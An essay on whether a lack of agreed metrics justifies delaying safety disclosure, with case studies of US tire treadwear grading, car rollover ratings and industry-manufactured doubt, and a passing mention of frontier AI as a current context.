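# How a lack of agreed metrics becomes a reason to delay safety disclosure

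## Agreed metrics, safety disclosure and the argument for waiting

Safety disclosure is the publication of information about how dangerous a product or activity is, such as how easily a car rolls over, how many patients die after surgery at a given hospital, or what a chemical plant releases into the air. Much of this information is numerical, and companies and regulators have often withheld it on the ground that there was no agreed way to measure it. In 1983, for example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration suspended the grades it required for how long tires last, because the tests behind them gave varying results. The agency rejected the view that "some information, or a less than perfect-functioning system, is better than no information". It reasoned that consumers would take the government's involvement as a sign of certainty that the tests did not justify. Judge Mikva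 quoted the agency's statement in *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), the ruling that overturned the suspension.

Disputes like this have come up repeatedly over cigarettes, nuclear reactors, hospitals and driverless cars. They now matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The vocabulary, in a restaurant kitchen

A metric is a defined procedure that turns some property of a product or activity into a number or grade. In Los Angeles County, health inspectors grade restaurants from A to C, and since 1998 each restaurant has had to post its grade in the window. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen disclosure policies and counts this one among the successes. The grade is an agreed metric, which means that the main parties accept it or, as here, the law prescribes it. Diners can therefore use it to compare one kitchen with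 another.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If two inspectors visit the same kitchen on the same afternoon and one gives it an A while the other gives it a C, the grade is unreliable. Validity is how well a metric tracks the risk it is meant to stand for. Diners care about their chance of falling ill, but inspectors can't see that risk, so they use proxies, which are easier to measure, such as the fridge temperature and the state of the chopping boards.

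Inspectors can agree on grades that don't track the risk of illness. If they all graded only the shine on the floor, they would agree almost perfectly, but diners would learn almost nothing about salmonella. More inspections would not correct a misleading proxy like this. A grade that varies between visits but does track the risk is more useful than it looks, because its random errors average out as inspections accumulate.

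Suppose a county knows that dirty kitchens make people ill but has no grading scheme, and its doctors, cooks and inspectors cannot agree on what one should contain. The county is in a metric vacuum, a period in which people recognize a risk but have no agreed metric for it. If it publishes its inspectors' rough ratings anyway, with a warning that their methods differ, it is making an interim disclosure. An interim disclosure is any safety information published during a metric vacuum and produced by methods known to be imperfect.

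### Four kinds of disclosure

How badly the county needs an agreed metric depends on what it wants to publish.

A score, such as a restaurant's letter grade, needs an agreed metric most because its whole use is comparison. Somebody has to decide how many mouse droppings outweigh a well-kept fridge. A rating saves the reader time but leaves that judgment to whoever designed the formula.

A raw quantity is an amount or a count reported without a judgment about what it means, such as the temperature of the fridge or the number of customers who reported being ill last year. People must agree on the unit and the counting rules, but they can still disagree about what the quantity implies for anyone's health. US law on toxic releases requires factories to report the pounds of each listed chemical they release, but not to estimate how toxic it is or who breathes it. Loose counting rules can still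 make such reports misleading. Factories could choose among estimating techniques, and Fung and colleagues found that a change of technique sometimes produced a sudden drop in reported pollution that did not necessarily reflect a real drop.

An incident report describes one harmful or near-harmful event, such as a wedding where forty guests fell ill and an inspector traced the illness to the chicken. Reporting requires a rule about which events to include, but a report can be useful without a score. If readers compare restaurants by their number of reports, they are using the reports as a metric and face a metric's problems. A restaurant that serves more meals or reports incidents more readily will look worse.

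Describing methods requires no agreed metric. A kitchen, for example, can describe how it stores its meat, how often the inspector comes, and what she checks and skips. People also need such descriptions to build an agreed metric, because nobody can reconcile two grading schemes without knowing how each works.

### The argument for waiting

Set out in full, the case for withholding information during a metric vacuum has four premises.

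- **P1.** There is no agreed metric.
- **P2.** Without one, published figures will mislead.
- **P3.** Misleading figures do more harm than none.
- **P4.** An adequate metric will arrive in tolerable time if disclosure waits.
- **Conclusion.** So disclosure should wait.

P4 is easy to leave unspoken, but without it the argument supports never publishing as much as it supports waiting.

People with nothing to hide make much of the case for waiting, so it would be a mistake to treat it all as a pretext. Fung, Graham and Weil set out to learn how governments could make disclosure work, and they list agreement on metrics among six conditions under which it works best. They give the example of schools, where parents, teachers and officials cannot agree whether test scores capture how good a school is, which makes the published information less credible. Six years later, in *Targeting Transparency*,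 Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) wrote more bluntly that policymakers must look for other approaches where no consensus metrics exist.

The harms that P3 refers to are real, too. A bad figure can change conduct as well as beliefs. Weil and colleagues point out that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow or discourage the admission of high-risk patients. A bad figure can also make people less likely to trust a better one later. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 left people so unsure what to do that many came to ignore them, and Fung and colleagues feared that the public would then disregard a genuine warning. Being open about the uncertainty does not fully solve the problem. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* (2022) says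 that laypeople may put stated uncertainty down to a lack of expertise and trust the source less, although it also recommends that gaps in the data should not delay protection.

The same people often have both honest and self-serving reasons for waiting. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for a system to disclose medical errors, and the main American associations of doctors and hospitals opposed naming individual hospitals. They feared lawsuits and embarrassment. They also doubted that anyone could adequately adjust the figures for differences between hospitals' patients, which is a serious statistical objection. Motive is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument for waiting is sound, and each of its premises needs to be checked separately.

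Even in its strongest form, the argument supports less than people use it to support. Where a metric is missing, Weil and colleagues advise using another tool, such as a safety standard or a ban, which is very different from doing nothing until a metric exists. P2 also concerns only figures. A restaurant owner who shows that no fair grade exists has given a reason against publishing grades, but not against publishing an account of last month's outbreak or the kitchen's cleaning schedule.

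### Missing metrics, missing data, secrecy and manufactured doubt

Three other situations can look much like a metric vacuum from outside, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is a lack of data. A county with an excellent grading scheme for kitchens but no inspectors has a way to measure them and hasn't used it. The remedy is to collect the data, as the law on toxic releases forced factories to do. Many factories had never before added up what they released.

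Information can also be missing because somebody has it and keeps it secret. When Fung and colleagues wrote, most American communities inspected their restaurants but left the results in government files. The inspectors had already done the measuring, so the public's lack of information was not a measurement problem.

The third is manufactured doubt about whether a harm exists. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money. Michaels and Monforton (2005), in *Manufacturing Uncertainty*, give the example of aspirin and Reye's syndrome, an illness that killed one in three of the children who developed it. By 1980 four studies had linked it to aspirin taken during flu or chickenpox, and the federal Centers for Disease Control alerted doctors. The aspirin industry listed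 17 flaws in the studies, asked for better ones, and with help from the White House budget office delayed mandatory warning labels by four years. A tobacco executive had summed up the general method as "Doubt is our product." Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, drew on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which she and fellow historian Erik Conway traced the same method through disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

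When the only obstacle to disclosure is a lack of agreed metrics, everyone accepts the danger and disagrees about how to measure it. The aspirin makers, however, denied the danger, and the warning they delayed was in plain words that needed no metric.

The boundary is not always clear, because a party can use measurement to manufacture doubt. Michaels (2020) describes in *Science for Sale* how consultants who defend hazardous products routinely dismiss exposure data as unreliable. *Silicosis history* summarizes work by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who showed how the American silica industry and its allies worked to shape what counted as silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, and how doctors measured it. Goldberg and Vandenberg identified 28 tactics across five campaigns, including those of the tobacco, coal and sugar industries. One tactic, used by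 four of the five groups, was to set rules for "proper" measurement while undermining the rules behind unwelcome findings.

That count cannot show how often complaints about measurement are dishonest, since Goldberg and Vandenberg chose the five groups for their destructive record. They also warn that some of the tactics have legitimate uses. Conduct is probably a better sign of sincerity than the complaint. Someone who sincerely believes a metric is missing has good reason to help build one, and in the meantime to publish whatever does not depend on it.

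### How numbers become trusted and comparable

P4 relies on the assumption that metrics will emerge if people wait. Historians and sociologists who have studied how metrics emerge describe much more conflict than P4 implies.

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the thesis of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it puts knowledge in a form that strangers can accept without trusting the judgment of whoever produced it. Experts who know one another can rely on skill and shared understanding, but they adopt fixed rules when outsiders stop trusting them. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standardized figures often mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgment instead. They knew their subject and were making the argument in P2, but regulators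 worried about investor confidence overrode them.

Porter's other main case concerns dams. From 1936, US law allowed a federal flood-control project only if its benefits exceeded its costs, as calculated by the Army Corps of Engineers. Railroads and electric utilities disliked public competition and attacked the Corps's figures before Congress. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used a different method. On the Kings River in California, the two methods gave contradictory results, which contributed to more than a decade of open political fighting. Porter writes that officials spelled out the methods of cost-benefit analysis in detail mainly in response to such attacks, and uniform rules followed. This is only one case, and it concerns money rather than safety, but the dispute over figures came first and led to the agreed metric, which is the reverse of the order assumed in P4.

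Sociologists call the comparison of different entities according to a common metric "commensuration" (Espeland and Stevens, 1998, *Commensuration as a Social Process*). A letter grade, for example, lets people compare a taco stand with a banquet hall. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power and hold that calling something incommensurable has political stakes. So claiming that nobody can measure a given risk benefits some people and harms others. Sociologists largely neglected such questions until about 2008 but have since studied them seriously (Berman and Hirschman, 2018, *The Sociology of Quantification*).

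*Measurement in the Social Sciences*, the National Academies' record of a workshop on common metrics, includes George Bohrnstedt's point that negotiation enters into measurement even in the physical sciences. David Grusky added that without an official measure, politics determines which of a "cacophony of measures" to feature. Politics also intrudes on the choice of an official measure, he said, but that is at least more transparent.

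P1 is therefore ambiguous. "There is no agreed metric" may mean that nobody knows how to measure the risk, or that several workable measures exist but the parties cannot agree on one because each makes somebody look bad. Research can solve the first problem, but the second requires bargaining or a legal order, which waiting does not provide.

### When disclosure changes behavior

A published figure does good or harm only if somebody acts on it. Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which users notice the information, understand it and change their choices, and companies notice the change and respond. The cycle can break at any step or run in the wrong direction. Shoppers may ignore the label on a packet of cookies, or they may switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, so that the label changes what they buy without making them healthier. Information works best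 when it reaches people at the moment of choice in a form they already understand, like the letter grade in a restaurant window. Few people will act on a crude interim figure buried in a technical report, so it is unlikely to help or mislead many. P3 therefore holds only if a figure is both wrong and influential.

The politics of disclosure also bear on P4. Disclosure burdens a few companies and benefits each member of a large public only a little, so opponents organize more easily than supporters, and disclosure rules tend to weaken once the scandal that prompted them fades. The rules improve when users organize or when some of the companies come to benefit. But Fung, Graham and Weil observe that companies usually see a benefit only after a disclosure system exists or looks inevitable. If that is right, delaying disclosure until a metric is agreed removes much of the incentive to build one.

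Financial reporting is their main example of improvement. US laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies to disclose their finances, but the Securities and Exchange Commission did not require uniform accounting standards until the 1970s. For some forty years investors worked with accounts that were only partly comparable, yet they judge that the system became markedly broader and more accurate over time. This is in tension with their own condition that disclosure works best where people agree on metrics, though perhaps disclosure can help produce that agreement. Even uniform rules have limits, since, as Porter remarks, perfectly legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading.

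Whether safety metrics develop in the same way is a historical question. For any industry, we can ask how long it took to agree on a metric after people recognized the risk, who drove the work and who resisted it, and whether interim disclosure helped or hurt compared with the advertising, reputation and guesswork that people would otherwise have relied on.

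## How accurate must a published figure be? Tire grades in the United States

An unreliable published figure can mislead. The treadwear grades that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspended in 1983 were unreliable, and government statisticians later worked out how unreliable they were. The grades are therefore a good test of P2.

The American system gives ordinary passenger tires three grades. The treadwear grade is a number for comparing how long tires last. The traction grade covers stopping on wet pavement, and the temperature grade covers resistance to the heat that builds up at speed and can make a tire fail suddenly.

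The 1983 dispute concerned treadwear, which is mainly a matter of value for money. In its first ruling on the grades, *B. F. Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1976), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit quoted Senator Magnuson telling the Senate that grading had "very little to do with minimum safety standards". A House committee disagreed. NHTSA told the Speaker of the House in 1975 that grading was "first and foremost consumer information rather than traffic safety", though it had a reason to say so, since a safety test facility would have needed approval from congressional committees. Ten years later its chief counsel, Jones (1985), wrote in *FMVSS Interpretation* that traction and temperature grades mattered far more for safety than treadwear did. A margin of error that is tolerable for treadwear may be too wide for traction, because a wrong traction grade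 could contribute to a crash rather than just cost the buyer some money.

### Thirteen years from law to label

In 1966 Congress gave the government two years to produce a tire grading system, although nobody had a standard test for treadwear or wet traction. In October 1968 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, recommended a scheme that included road tests on designated routes. Rulemaking staff at NHTSA's predecessor doubted that such tests would give repeatable results, and the research went on. Officials who had worked on the scheme later said it could have served as an interim standard as early as 1970. The General Accounting Office eventually audited the delay and published *Delays in establishing uniform quality grading system for motor vehicle tires*.

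NHTSA proposed a rule in 1971 that left out treadwear and traction, the two properties that mattered most to buyers. Industry was hostile to the proposal and consumer groups disliked it too, and the agency withdrew it in 1972. The next version compared every tire with a standard "control tire". NHTSA issued that rule in January 1974 but revoked it in May, because it had received only two bids to make the control tire and considered neither acceptable. By then a consumer organization headed by Ralph Nader had sued the agency over the missed deadline. The settlement forced a new proposal within weeks, and the final rule followed in May 1975. It required everyone to test on the same roads near San Angelo, Texas, instead of using a control tire.

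Goodrich and seven other tire companies challenged the rule, arguing among many other things that the grades would often be "affirmatively misleading". The Sixth Circuit compared the tests to a household yardstick, which changes length slightly with heat and damp, making it too inaccurate for a die shop but good enough for use at home. The judges held that the law called for "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable grading procedures, not theoretical perfection", because a low grade could not get a tire banned and would mostly lower its price.

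The judges took two complaints about misleading grades seriously. The temperature grade assumed a properly inflated and loaded tire, and the traction test covered braking in a straight line but not cornering. They told NHTSA to consider putting warnings on the paper labels but let both grades stand. They also sent the choice of "monitoring tires", which the test used to correct for road and weather conditions, back to the agency because it had relied on a single flawed trial of one of them.

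NHTSA then found signs that radial tires did not wear at a constant rate, as its formula assumed. It postponed grading radials and prepared to start with the two older types. The companies sued again, arguing that the agency had to grade all types at once and that the monitoring tires could vary by as much as ten grades. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments in *B. F. Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1979). Experts for the two sides had disagreed about the monitoring tires, and the judges would not overrule the agency for believing its own experts. The first grades took effect in April 1979, thirteen years after the law, and grades for radials followed in April 1980.

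### The road test at San Angelo

The 1975 rule set out the treadwear test in detail. It worked like this:

1. Up to four cars form a convoy. One carries four monitoring tires, which come from a single production batch so that they are nearly identical. The others carry the tires under test.
2. The drivers cover 800 miles to break the tires in. The crew lets the tires cool and measures the depth of each groove at six points, to a thousandth of an inch (a "mil").
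3. The convoy drives another 6,400 miles, or 16 laps of a 400-mile course on public roads. Every 800 miles the crew measures the tread again, moves the tires to different wheels and changes the order of the cars.
4. The tester fits a straight line through the nine depth measurements. Its slope is the tire's wear rate, in mils per 1,000 miles.
5. The tester divides the monitoring tires' standard wear rate by the rate they showed in this convoy, and multiplies the wear rate of each tire under test by the result. This is the correction for road and weather.
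6. The tester projects how far the tire would go before only 1/16 of an inch (62 mils) of tread remained. The grade is that distance as a percentage of 30,000 miles, rounded down to the nearest ten.

Suppose a tire has 362 mils of tread after break-in and loses 8 mils per 1,000 miles. The monitoring tires normally lose 4 but lose 5 in this convoy, perhaps because the weather is hot. The correction factor is 4/5, or 0.8, which lowers the tire's wear rate to 6.4. At that rate, its 300 mils of usable tread would last about 46,900 miles, and the break-in adds 800. The total is 159 percent of 30,000 miles, so the tire gets a grade of 150. Without the correction, the grade would be 120.

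Manufacturers ran these tests on their own tires, and NHTSA used the same course to check them. A manufacturer could print a lower grade than the test gave, which later caused as much trouble as the test itself.

### How much the results varied

Before the suspension, the manufacturers gave NHTSA data in which retests of similar tires differed by up to 80 points. Results generally ran from 100 to 300, so an error of that size could make a mediocre tire look good. But Mikva pointed out in *Public Citizen v. Steed* that the companies had reported differences of up to 110 points in the 1970s, when the agency was defending the test.

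The largest difference ever seen between two tests of the same type of tire is a poor guide to the usual difference. A study finished in May 1983, three months after the suspension took effect, concluded that the average grade of nominally identical radial tires should not shift by more than 24 percent from one convoy to another. *Statistical Analysis of Tire Treadwear Data* (Yarmus, Walter and Mengert, 1985) put the figure at 23 percent, based on NHTSA's own tests of 1980 and 1981. Those tests covered about 800 tires of roughly 100 types and usually put each type through two convoys. On the second test, about half of the types came within 10 points of their first result and 88 percent came within 30, but one type shifted by 90. The 1985 figure is a 95 percent limit, which about one retest in twenty would exceed, whereas Mikva took the 24 percent to be the largest shift possible.

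Yarmus and colleagues found that the correction based on NHTSA's monitoring tires removed more than half of the variation between convoys. Their figures may still make the test look better than it is, because the two convoys usually ran about two weeks apart, in much the same weather. In the manufacturers' data, where tests of the same tire were often further apart, the correction removed only 25 to 40 percent of the variation.

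### What a buyer can learn from an imprecise grade

Take the 24 percent and read it as harshly as possible, so that any grade may be wrong by 24 percent in either direction. A tire that deserves grade H might then score as little as 0.76 × H, and a worse tire that deserves grade L might score as much as 1.24 × L. The two cannot swap places if

0.76 × H > 1.24 × L, that is, if H / L > 1.24 / 0.76 ≈ 1.63.

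The ratio is the same if the buyer starts from the measured grades and works back to the deserved ones. A buyer choosing between a 200 and a 120 can therefore be sure which will wear better on the San Angelo course, because 200 is 1.67 times 120. The buyer can't be sure with a 200 and a 160, because the first tire could deserve as little as 161 and the second as much as 211.

The scale has 21 grades between 100 and 300, but on this reading only about three, such as 100, 170 and 280, are certain to be distinct from one another. That is still enough for a buyer who only wants to avoid the tires that wear out fastest.

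This calculation is also too pessimistic because it assumes that both errors are as large as possible and in opposite directions. The 24 percent figure describes the gap between two test results, so it already includes the errors of both. Yarmus and colleagues calculated that a difference of more than 47 points between two tires was statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level. Smaller differences are a poor basis for a guarantee, but they are still useful to a buyer as long as the errors are random. If the errors follow a bell curve, the scatter in the 1985 study implies that a tire with a test grade of 200 would outlast one with a grade of 180 about four times in five.

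Yarmus and colleagues suggested showing the error on the label, either as a range such as 200 plus or minus 45 or as letters that each covered a wide band of scores. NHTSA kept the plain numbers. A buyer who thinks tires graded 190 and 200 differ is misled mainly by the fine scale, which NHTSA could have made coarser without improving the test.

### The suspension and the court's answer

In February 1981 NHTSA proposed a standard procedure for turning test results into printed grades, but did nothing more with it. That spring it listed tire grading among the rules it might change to help the American car industry. It first considered keeping the treadwear grade and dropping the other two, which had more bearing on safety. In 1982 it proposed suspending treadwear grading instead, and it did so in February 1983. NHTSA told a correspondent that new molds made from that August had to leave out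 the treadwear grade.

NHTSA had a respectable case. Its staff had visited San Angelo and found problems with the scales, the depth probes and the wheel alignment. Some testing companies hung weights on the outside of the cars, and some fitted heavy deer guards. The agency believed that other causes of variation remained to be found. Two companies with similar test results might also print very different grades. A buyer who trusted the grades because they carried the government's authority could then pay more for a worse tire. The agency estimated that treadwear grading cost the industry around $10 million a year, and it saw no reason to impose that cost for information that might do harm.

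The court found two faults with this, the first of which concerned the evidence. NHTSA had listed many possible causes of variation in the results without showing how much variation they produced, and it relied on manufacturers' data much like the data that it and the Sixth Circuit had earlier found unpersuasive. In Mikva's view, the record would have supported improving the treadwear grades but did not show that buyers would be better informed without them.

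The second fault was that NHTSA had not properly considered remedies. It had conceded that the problems with probes, scales and alignment looked easy to correct. It could have set rules for loading the cars and for deer guards. It had even drafted a better procedure for assigning grades, but it suspended the program without asking for comments on the draft. The manufacturer Uniroyal, which had sued over the 1975 rule, proposed improvements to the test in January 1983 and, like Public Citizen, petitioned the agency to reconsider the suspension.

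Underneath both faults lay a change in what the grades were for. In 1975 NHTSA had wanted a grade to be a guaranteed minimum, a level that a buyer could be reasonably certain the tires of that line would exceed. A cautious company that printed 150 on a tire that had tested at 200 did no harm to that purpose. The agency's data indicated that manufacturers were consistently undergrading in this way, so the guarantee was mostly sound. (Yarmus and colleagues found that in 9 percent of the agency's tests, tires fell short of their printed grade by up to 20 points, a gap well within the test's own scatter.)

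By 1983 NHTSA was judging the same grades by how well they ranked tires. Undergrading is then a serious defect unless every company does it to the same degree, because the undergraded tire marked 150 will look worse than a rival's tire that tested at 180 and is marked 180. The agency cited the poor ranking as a reason to end the program, although it had never completed the rule change that would have made ranking the program's purpose. The court took no position on which purpose was better. It held that NHTSA could not abolish a program that served its original purpose merely because it failed at a different one.

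The agency's argument here was stronger than the court allowed. The 1975 rule required a label describing the treadwear grade as "a comparative rating" and stating that a tire graded 200 would wear twice as well on the government course as one graded 100. Buyers who used the grades to rank tires were therefore following the label. But that was a reason to standardize the grades or rewrite the label, and NHTSA could have done either while the program ran.

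For P2, this means that anyone who calls a figure too inaccurate to publish must first say what readers will use it for. The same printed grades worked fairly well as minimums but poorly for ranking tires. The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. Congress had already required tire grades, so the judges did not have to decide whether rough figures are better than none where no law requires them. Mikva's opinion also cites no measurement of what buyers gained or lost by relying on the grades between 1979 and 1983, which a test of P3 would need.

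### The error that retesting could not reveal

NHTSA reinstated treadwear grading in December 1984. By then, a different and probably worse error had been building up for years in the monitoring tires.

Whenever the agency bought a new batch of monitoring tires, it set their standard wear rate by running them alongside tires left over from the previous batch. In 1980, for example, the old batch had a standard rate of 4.16 mils per 1,000 miles but wore at 5.29. The agency treated the whole difference as the effect of a harsher road, so it multiplied the new batch's measured rate, 4.76, by 4.16/5.29 to get a standard rate of 3.74. But the old tires had been in storage, and rubber can wear faster as it ages. If age caused some of the extra wear, the correction was too large, and the error carried over into the next batch's standard rate.

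In *Consumer Information Regulations Uniform Tire Quality Grading Standards* (1995), NHTSA named aging as the likely main cause and also suspected a flaw in the formula. The standard rate fell from 4.44 in 1975 to 1.34 by 1995. A lower standard rate means a longer projected life, so grades rose. A tire that wore at the same pace as the monitoring tires beside it would have received a grade more than three times as high on the 1995 baseline as on the original one. Some of the fall may have been real, since the agency changed suppliers and the newer monitoring tires may have lasted longer.

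Unlike random errors, this drift would not have averaged out over many tests. It did little harm to a buyer comparing two tires graded against the same batch, but it could badly mislead a buyer comparing a new model with one graded years before. The standard rate had already fallen by 16 percent by 1980, yet the drift was not among the reasons for the suspension that Mikva reviewed. NHTSA had stopped the program because of scatter that it could see in any pair of retests. The drift became clear only over a long series of batches, which the agency would not have had without running the program.

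When NHTSA asked for comments on the grades in 1994, several manufacturers urged it to drop the treadwear grade. Goodyear argued that mileage warranties were more useful to buyers. Bridgestone/Firestone and Dunlop also wanted the grade dropped, although both accepted that it was not misleading when buyers used it only to compare tires. Goodyear repeated its request after the 1995 proposal, and NHTSA refused in *Consumer Information Regulations* (1996). The agency replied that not all tires had warranties, that the terms varied, and that one manufacturer had acknowledged that warranties were not always based on test results. NHTSA's surveys showed that 74 percent of consumers knew of the treadwear grade and 29 percent considered it when buying tires.

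To stop further inflation, the agency permanently fixed the standard rate at 1.34, effective March 1998, but this left the existing inflation uncorrected. Going back to a stricter baseline could have meant retesting and regrading tires already in production, so NHTSA chose to keep new grades comparable with those on tires already in shops. NHTSA's *Consumer Guide to Uniform Tire Quality Grading* (2024) still lists treadwear, traction and temperature grades for most passenger car tires.

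## Does waiting produce a better measure? Car rollover ratings

NHTSA suspended its tire grades because the test behind them gave uneven results. For car rollovers, it put off publishing anything comparable while it waited for a better measure. Manufacturers offered the agency a simple measurement in 1973, and in January 2001 the agency published ratings based on that same measurement. This 28-year wait is a good test of P4, the premise that an adequate metric will arrive in tolerable time if disclosure waits.

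In the late 1990s, rollovers accounted for 7 percent of crashes serious enough to need a tow truck but 31 percent of deaths among people in cars and light trucks, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. SUVs rolled over most often, in about 32 percent of their single-vehicle crashes, compared with 13 percent for cars.

### The static stability factor

The measurement is the static stability factor, or SSF, which compares a vehicle's width with its height:

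SSF = T / 2H

T is the track width, the distance between the centers of the left and right tires. H is the height of the center of gravity above the road.

The formula comes from a balance of forces. When a vehicle slides sideways into a curb, its momentum acts like a sideways force F at the center of gravity, with a lever arm of H. The vehicle's weight W holds it down, with a lever arm of half the track width. A rigid vehicle starts to tip when

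F × H > W × T/2, that is, when F / W > T / 2H.

SSF is therefore the sideways force that would tip over a perfectly rigid vehicle, expressed as a multiple of the vehicle's weight. Real vehicles tip at somewhat lower forces because their tires and suspension flex.

Take an SUV with a track width of 60 inches and a center of gravity 27 inches above the road. Its SSF is 60/54, or 1.11. If the designers lower the center of gravity to 25 inches, the SSF rises to 60/50, or 1.20. In its final decision on the ratings, *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2001), NHTSA set these bands:

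| Stars | SSF | Chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.45 or more | under 10% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1.44 | 10 to 20% |
| 3 | 1.13 to 1.24 | 20 to 30% |
| 2 | 1.04 to 1.12 | 30 to 40% |
| 1 | 1.03 or less | 40% or more |

The first SUV gets two stars and the second gets three. Two inches is a realistic change. Mitsubishi lowered the Montero's center of gravity by about that much when it redesigned the car for the 2000 model year, while increasing its ground clearance.

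The percentages apply only once a vehicle is in a single-vehicle crash, typically because it has run off the road. They don't measure how likely the driver is to crash. By 2001 NHTSA could measure the height of a vehicle's center of gravity (H) to within half a percent, so SSF measurements varied far less than the tire test results, which had a scatter of 24 percent.

### Twenty-eight years of stops and starts

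In April 1973 NHTSA announced that it was considering a minimum standard for how well vehicles resisted rolling over in emergency maneuvers. Every manufacturer opposed it. They expected negligible benefits, feared a ban on whole types of vehicle, and pointed to unsolved problems with driving tests. Their trade association offered the static stability factor (SSF) as a substitute. General Motors argued that if the government had to act, it should give buyers these measurements "for the full range of highway vehicles".

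NHTSA continued with driving tests. Its researchers concluded that a vehicle's tendency to roll depended mainly on its geometry, which SSF measures. They also found that rollovers were hard to predict or produce on a test track, even on high-grip surfaces, so the agency ended the work in 1978.

NHTSA described an earlier decision on SSF in its request for comments on the ratings, *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Prevention* (2000). Congressman Timothy Wirth petitioned for a minimum SSF of 1.2 in 1986, and the agency refused in December 1987. It accepted that SSF "can reasonably predict" whether a vehicle already in a single-vehicle accident will roll over, but objected that SSF did not show how likely the vehicle was to get into such an accident. The 2001 star ratings used SSF only for the prediction that the agency had already accepted in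 1987.

Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, petitioned NHTSA for a rollover standard in 1988. This time the agency agreed to work on one, and over the next five years it studied more than 100,000 single-vehicle rollovers. It gave up in June 1994 because its simulations indicated that even a limit that most compact SUVs would fail would not appreciably reduce deaths and injuries, and it did not want to eliminate a popular type of vehicle for so little benefit.

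In the same notice the agency proposed labels for buyers, based on either of two measures related to SSF. One was the angle at which a vehicle starts to tip off a tilting platform, and the other was the calculated sideways speed at which hitting an obstacle would overturn it. Three months later Congress barred NHTSA from issuing a final rule on labels until the National Academy of Sciences had studied how best to explain vehicle safety to consumers. That study came out in March 1996. Consumers Union then petitioned for a driving test, and in 1997 the agency resumed track tests.

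NHTSA finally proposed ratings based on SSF in June 2000. According to a critical history by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, Senator Richard Shelby added language to a spending bill to delay the ratings until the National Academies had judged SSF scientifically valid. Support shifted toward the ratings after a scandal over rollovers of Ford Explorers with Firestone tires. Congress let the ratings go ahead while the Academies did their study, and in November 2000 it passed the TREAD Act, which ordered NHTSA to develop a driving test for rollover as well.

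Most of the reasons NHTSA gave before 1994 were against setting a minimum standard. A standard can take a vehicle off the market, so it needs a firmer basis than a published figure does. For two decades NHTSA pursued a standard, the kind of substitute that Weil and colleagues recommend, and ended up with neither a standard nor a rating. From 1984 manufacturers had to warn drivers of small SUVs that these vehicles handled differently from cars, but the warning did not help buyers compare one SUV with another.

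### Why the driving test was so hard to find

In about 95 percent of rollovers in single-vehicle crashes, something trips the vehicle, such as a curb, a ditch or soft soil. A driving test on smooth pavement imitates only the other 5 percent, in which the grip of the tires alone turns the vehicle over, although it looks more realistic than a calculation from two lengths. NHTSA still had reason to study these untripped rollovers, because they alarmed the public and the vehicle's design seemed most clearly at fault in them. The agency had also put their share at up to 10 percent until it audited its crash data in the late 1990s.

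Driving tests can also reward bad designs. A vehicle with slippery tires may spin or slide wide before it can tip, so it does well in the test but is no safer when it hits a curb. SSF is harder to game because designers can raise it only by making the vehicle wider or lower, and either change tends to make good handling easier to achieve.

In 1998 NHTSA put 12 vehicles through several maneuvers. With two minor exceptions, only vehicles in the bottom half on static measures such as SSF lifted two wheels off the ground. The agency concluded that driving tests were not yet better than static measurements for rating vehicles, which was close to what General Motors had told it 25 years earlier.

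### The manufacturers' later objection

By 2000 the manufacturers no longer wanted SSF. Toyota, Honda, Isuzu and others called it too simple because it ignored tires, suspension and electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels when the driver starts to lose control. In 1973 General Motors had considered tires and suspension secondary. The new objection had some basis, since stability control reached the American market only in 1997 and Consumers Union also thought SSF inadequate on its own.

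The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers went further, arguing that vehicle design was largely irrelevant to rollovers and that ratings would be inherently misleading. It said vehicles with a low SSF rolled over more often mainly because of who drove them and where. That is a reasonable hypothesis. If young men who drink and drive on fast rural roads favor pickups, for example, pickups will roll over often whatever their shape. In its own analysis, the Alliance attributed only 3 to 8 percent of the variation between vehicles to SSF.

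NHTSA traced that low figure to one added variable, which separated collisions with pedestrians, animals and parked cars from other single-vehicle crashes. Those collisions rarely end in a rollover because they involve little that could trip a vehicle. The Alliance was in effect comparing the benefit of a higher SSF with the benefit of removing the curbs and ditches that trip vehicles. NHTSA replied that the same method could "demonstrate" that seat belts were nearly useless.

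### How well SSF predicted rollovers

The agency's own evidence came from police reports of about 224,000 single-vehicle crashes involving 100 vehicle models. Boyd reports in *NHTSA's NCAP Rollover Resistance Rating System* that the statistical model accounted for 88 percent of the variation between vehicle models in how often they rolled over (an R squared of 0.88).

That number reflects more than SSF, because NHTSA's model also included the drivers' age and sex, alcohol, darkness, speed limits, curves and other conditions, along with adjustments for differences between states. In the agency's first analysis, of about 185,000 crashes, SSF and the state adjustments alone gave an R squared of 0.73. The driver and road conditions gave 0.58 without SSF and 0.88 with it. SSF therefore accounted for roughly 70 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, which is hard to reconcile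 with the Alliance's claim that the vehicle hardly matters. A vehicle with an SSF of 1.00 was about six times as likely to roll over in a crash as one with an SSF of 1.53.

These figures are averages for whole car models, which are much easier to predict than the outcome of any one crash. But the average is the relevant figure for a buyer choosing between models.

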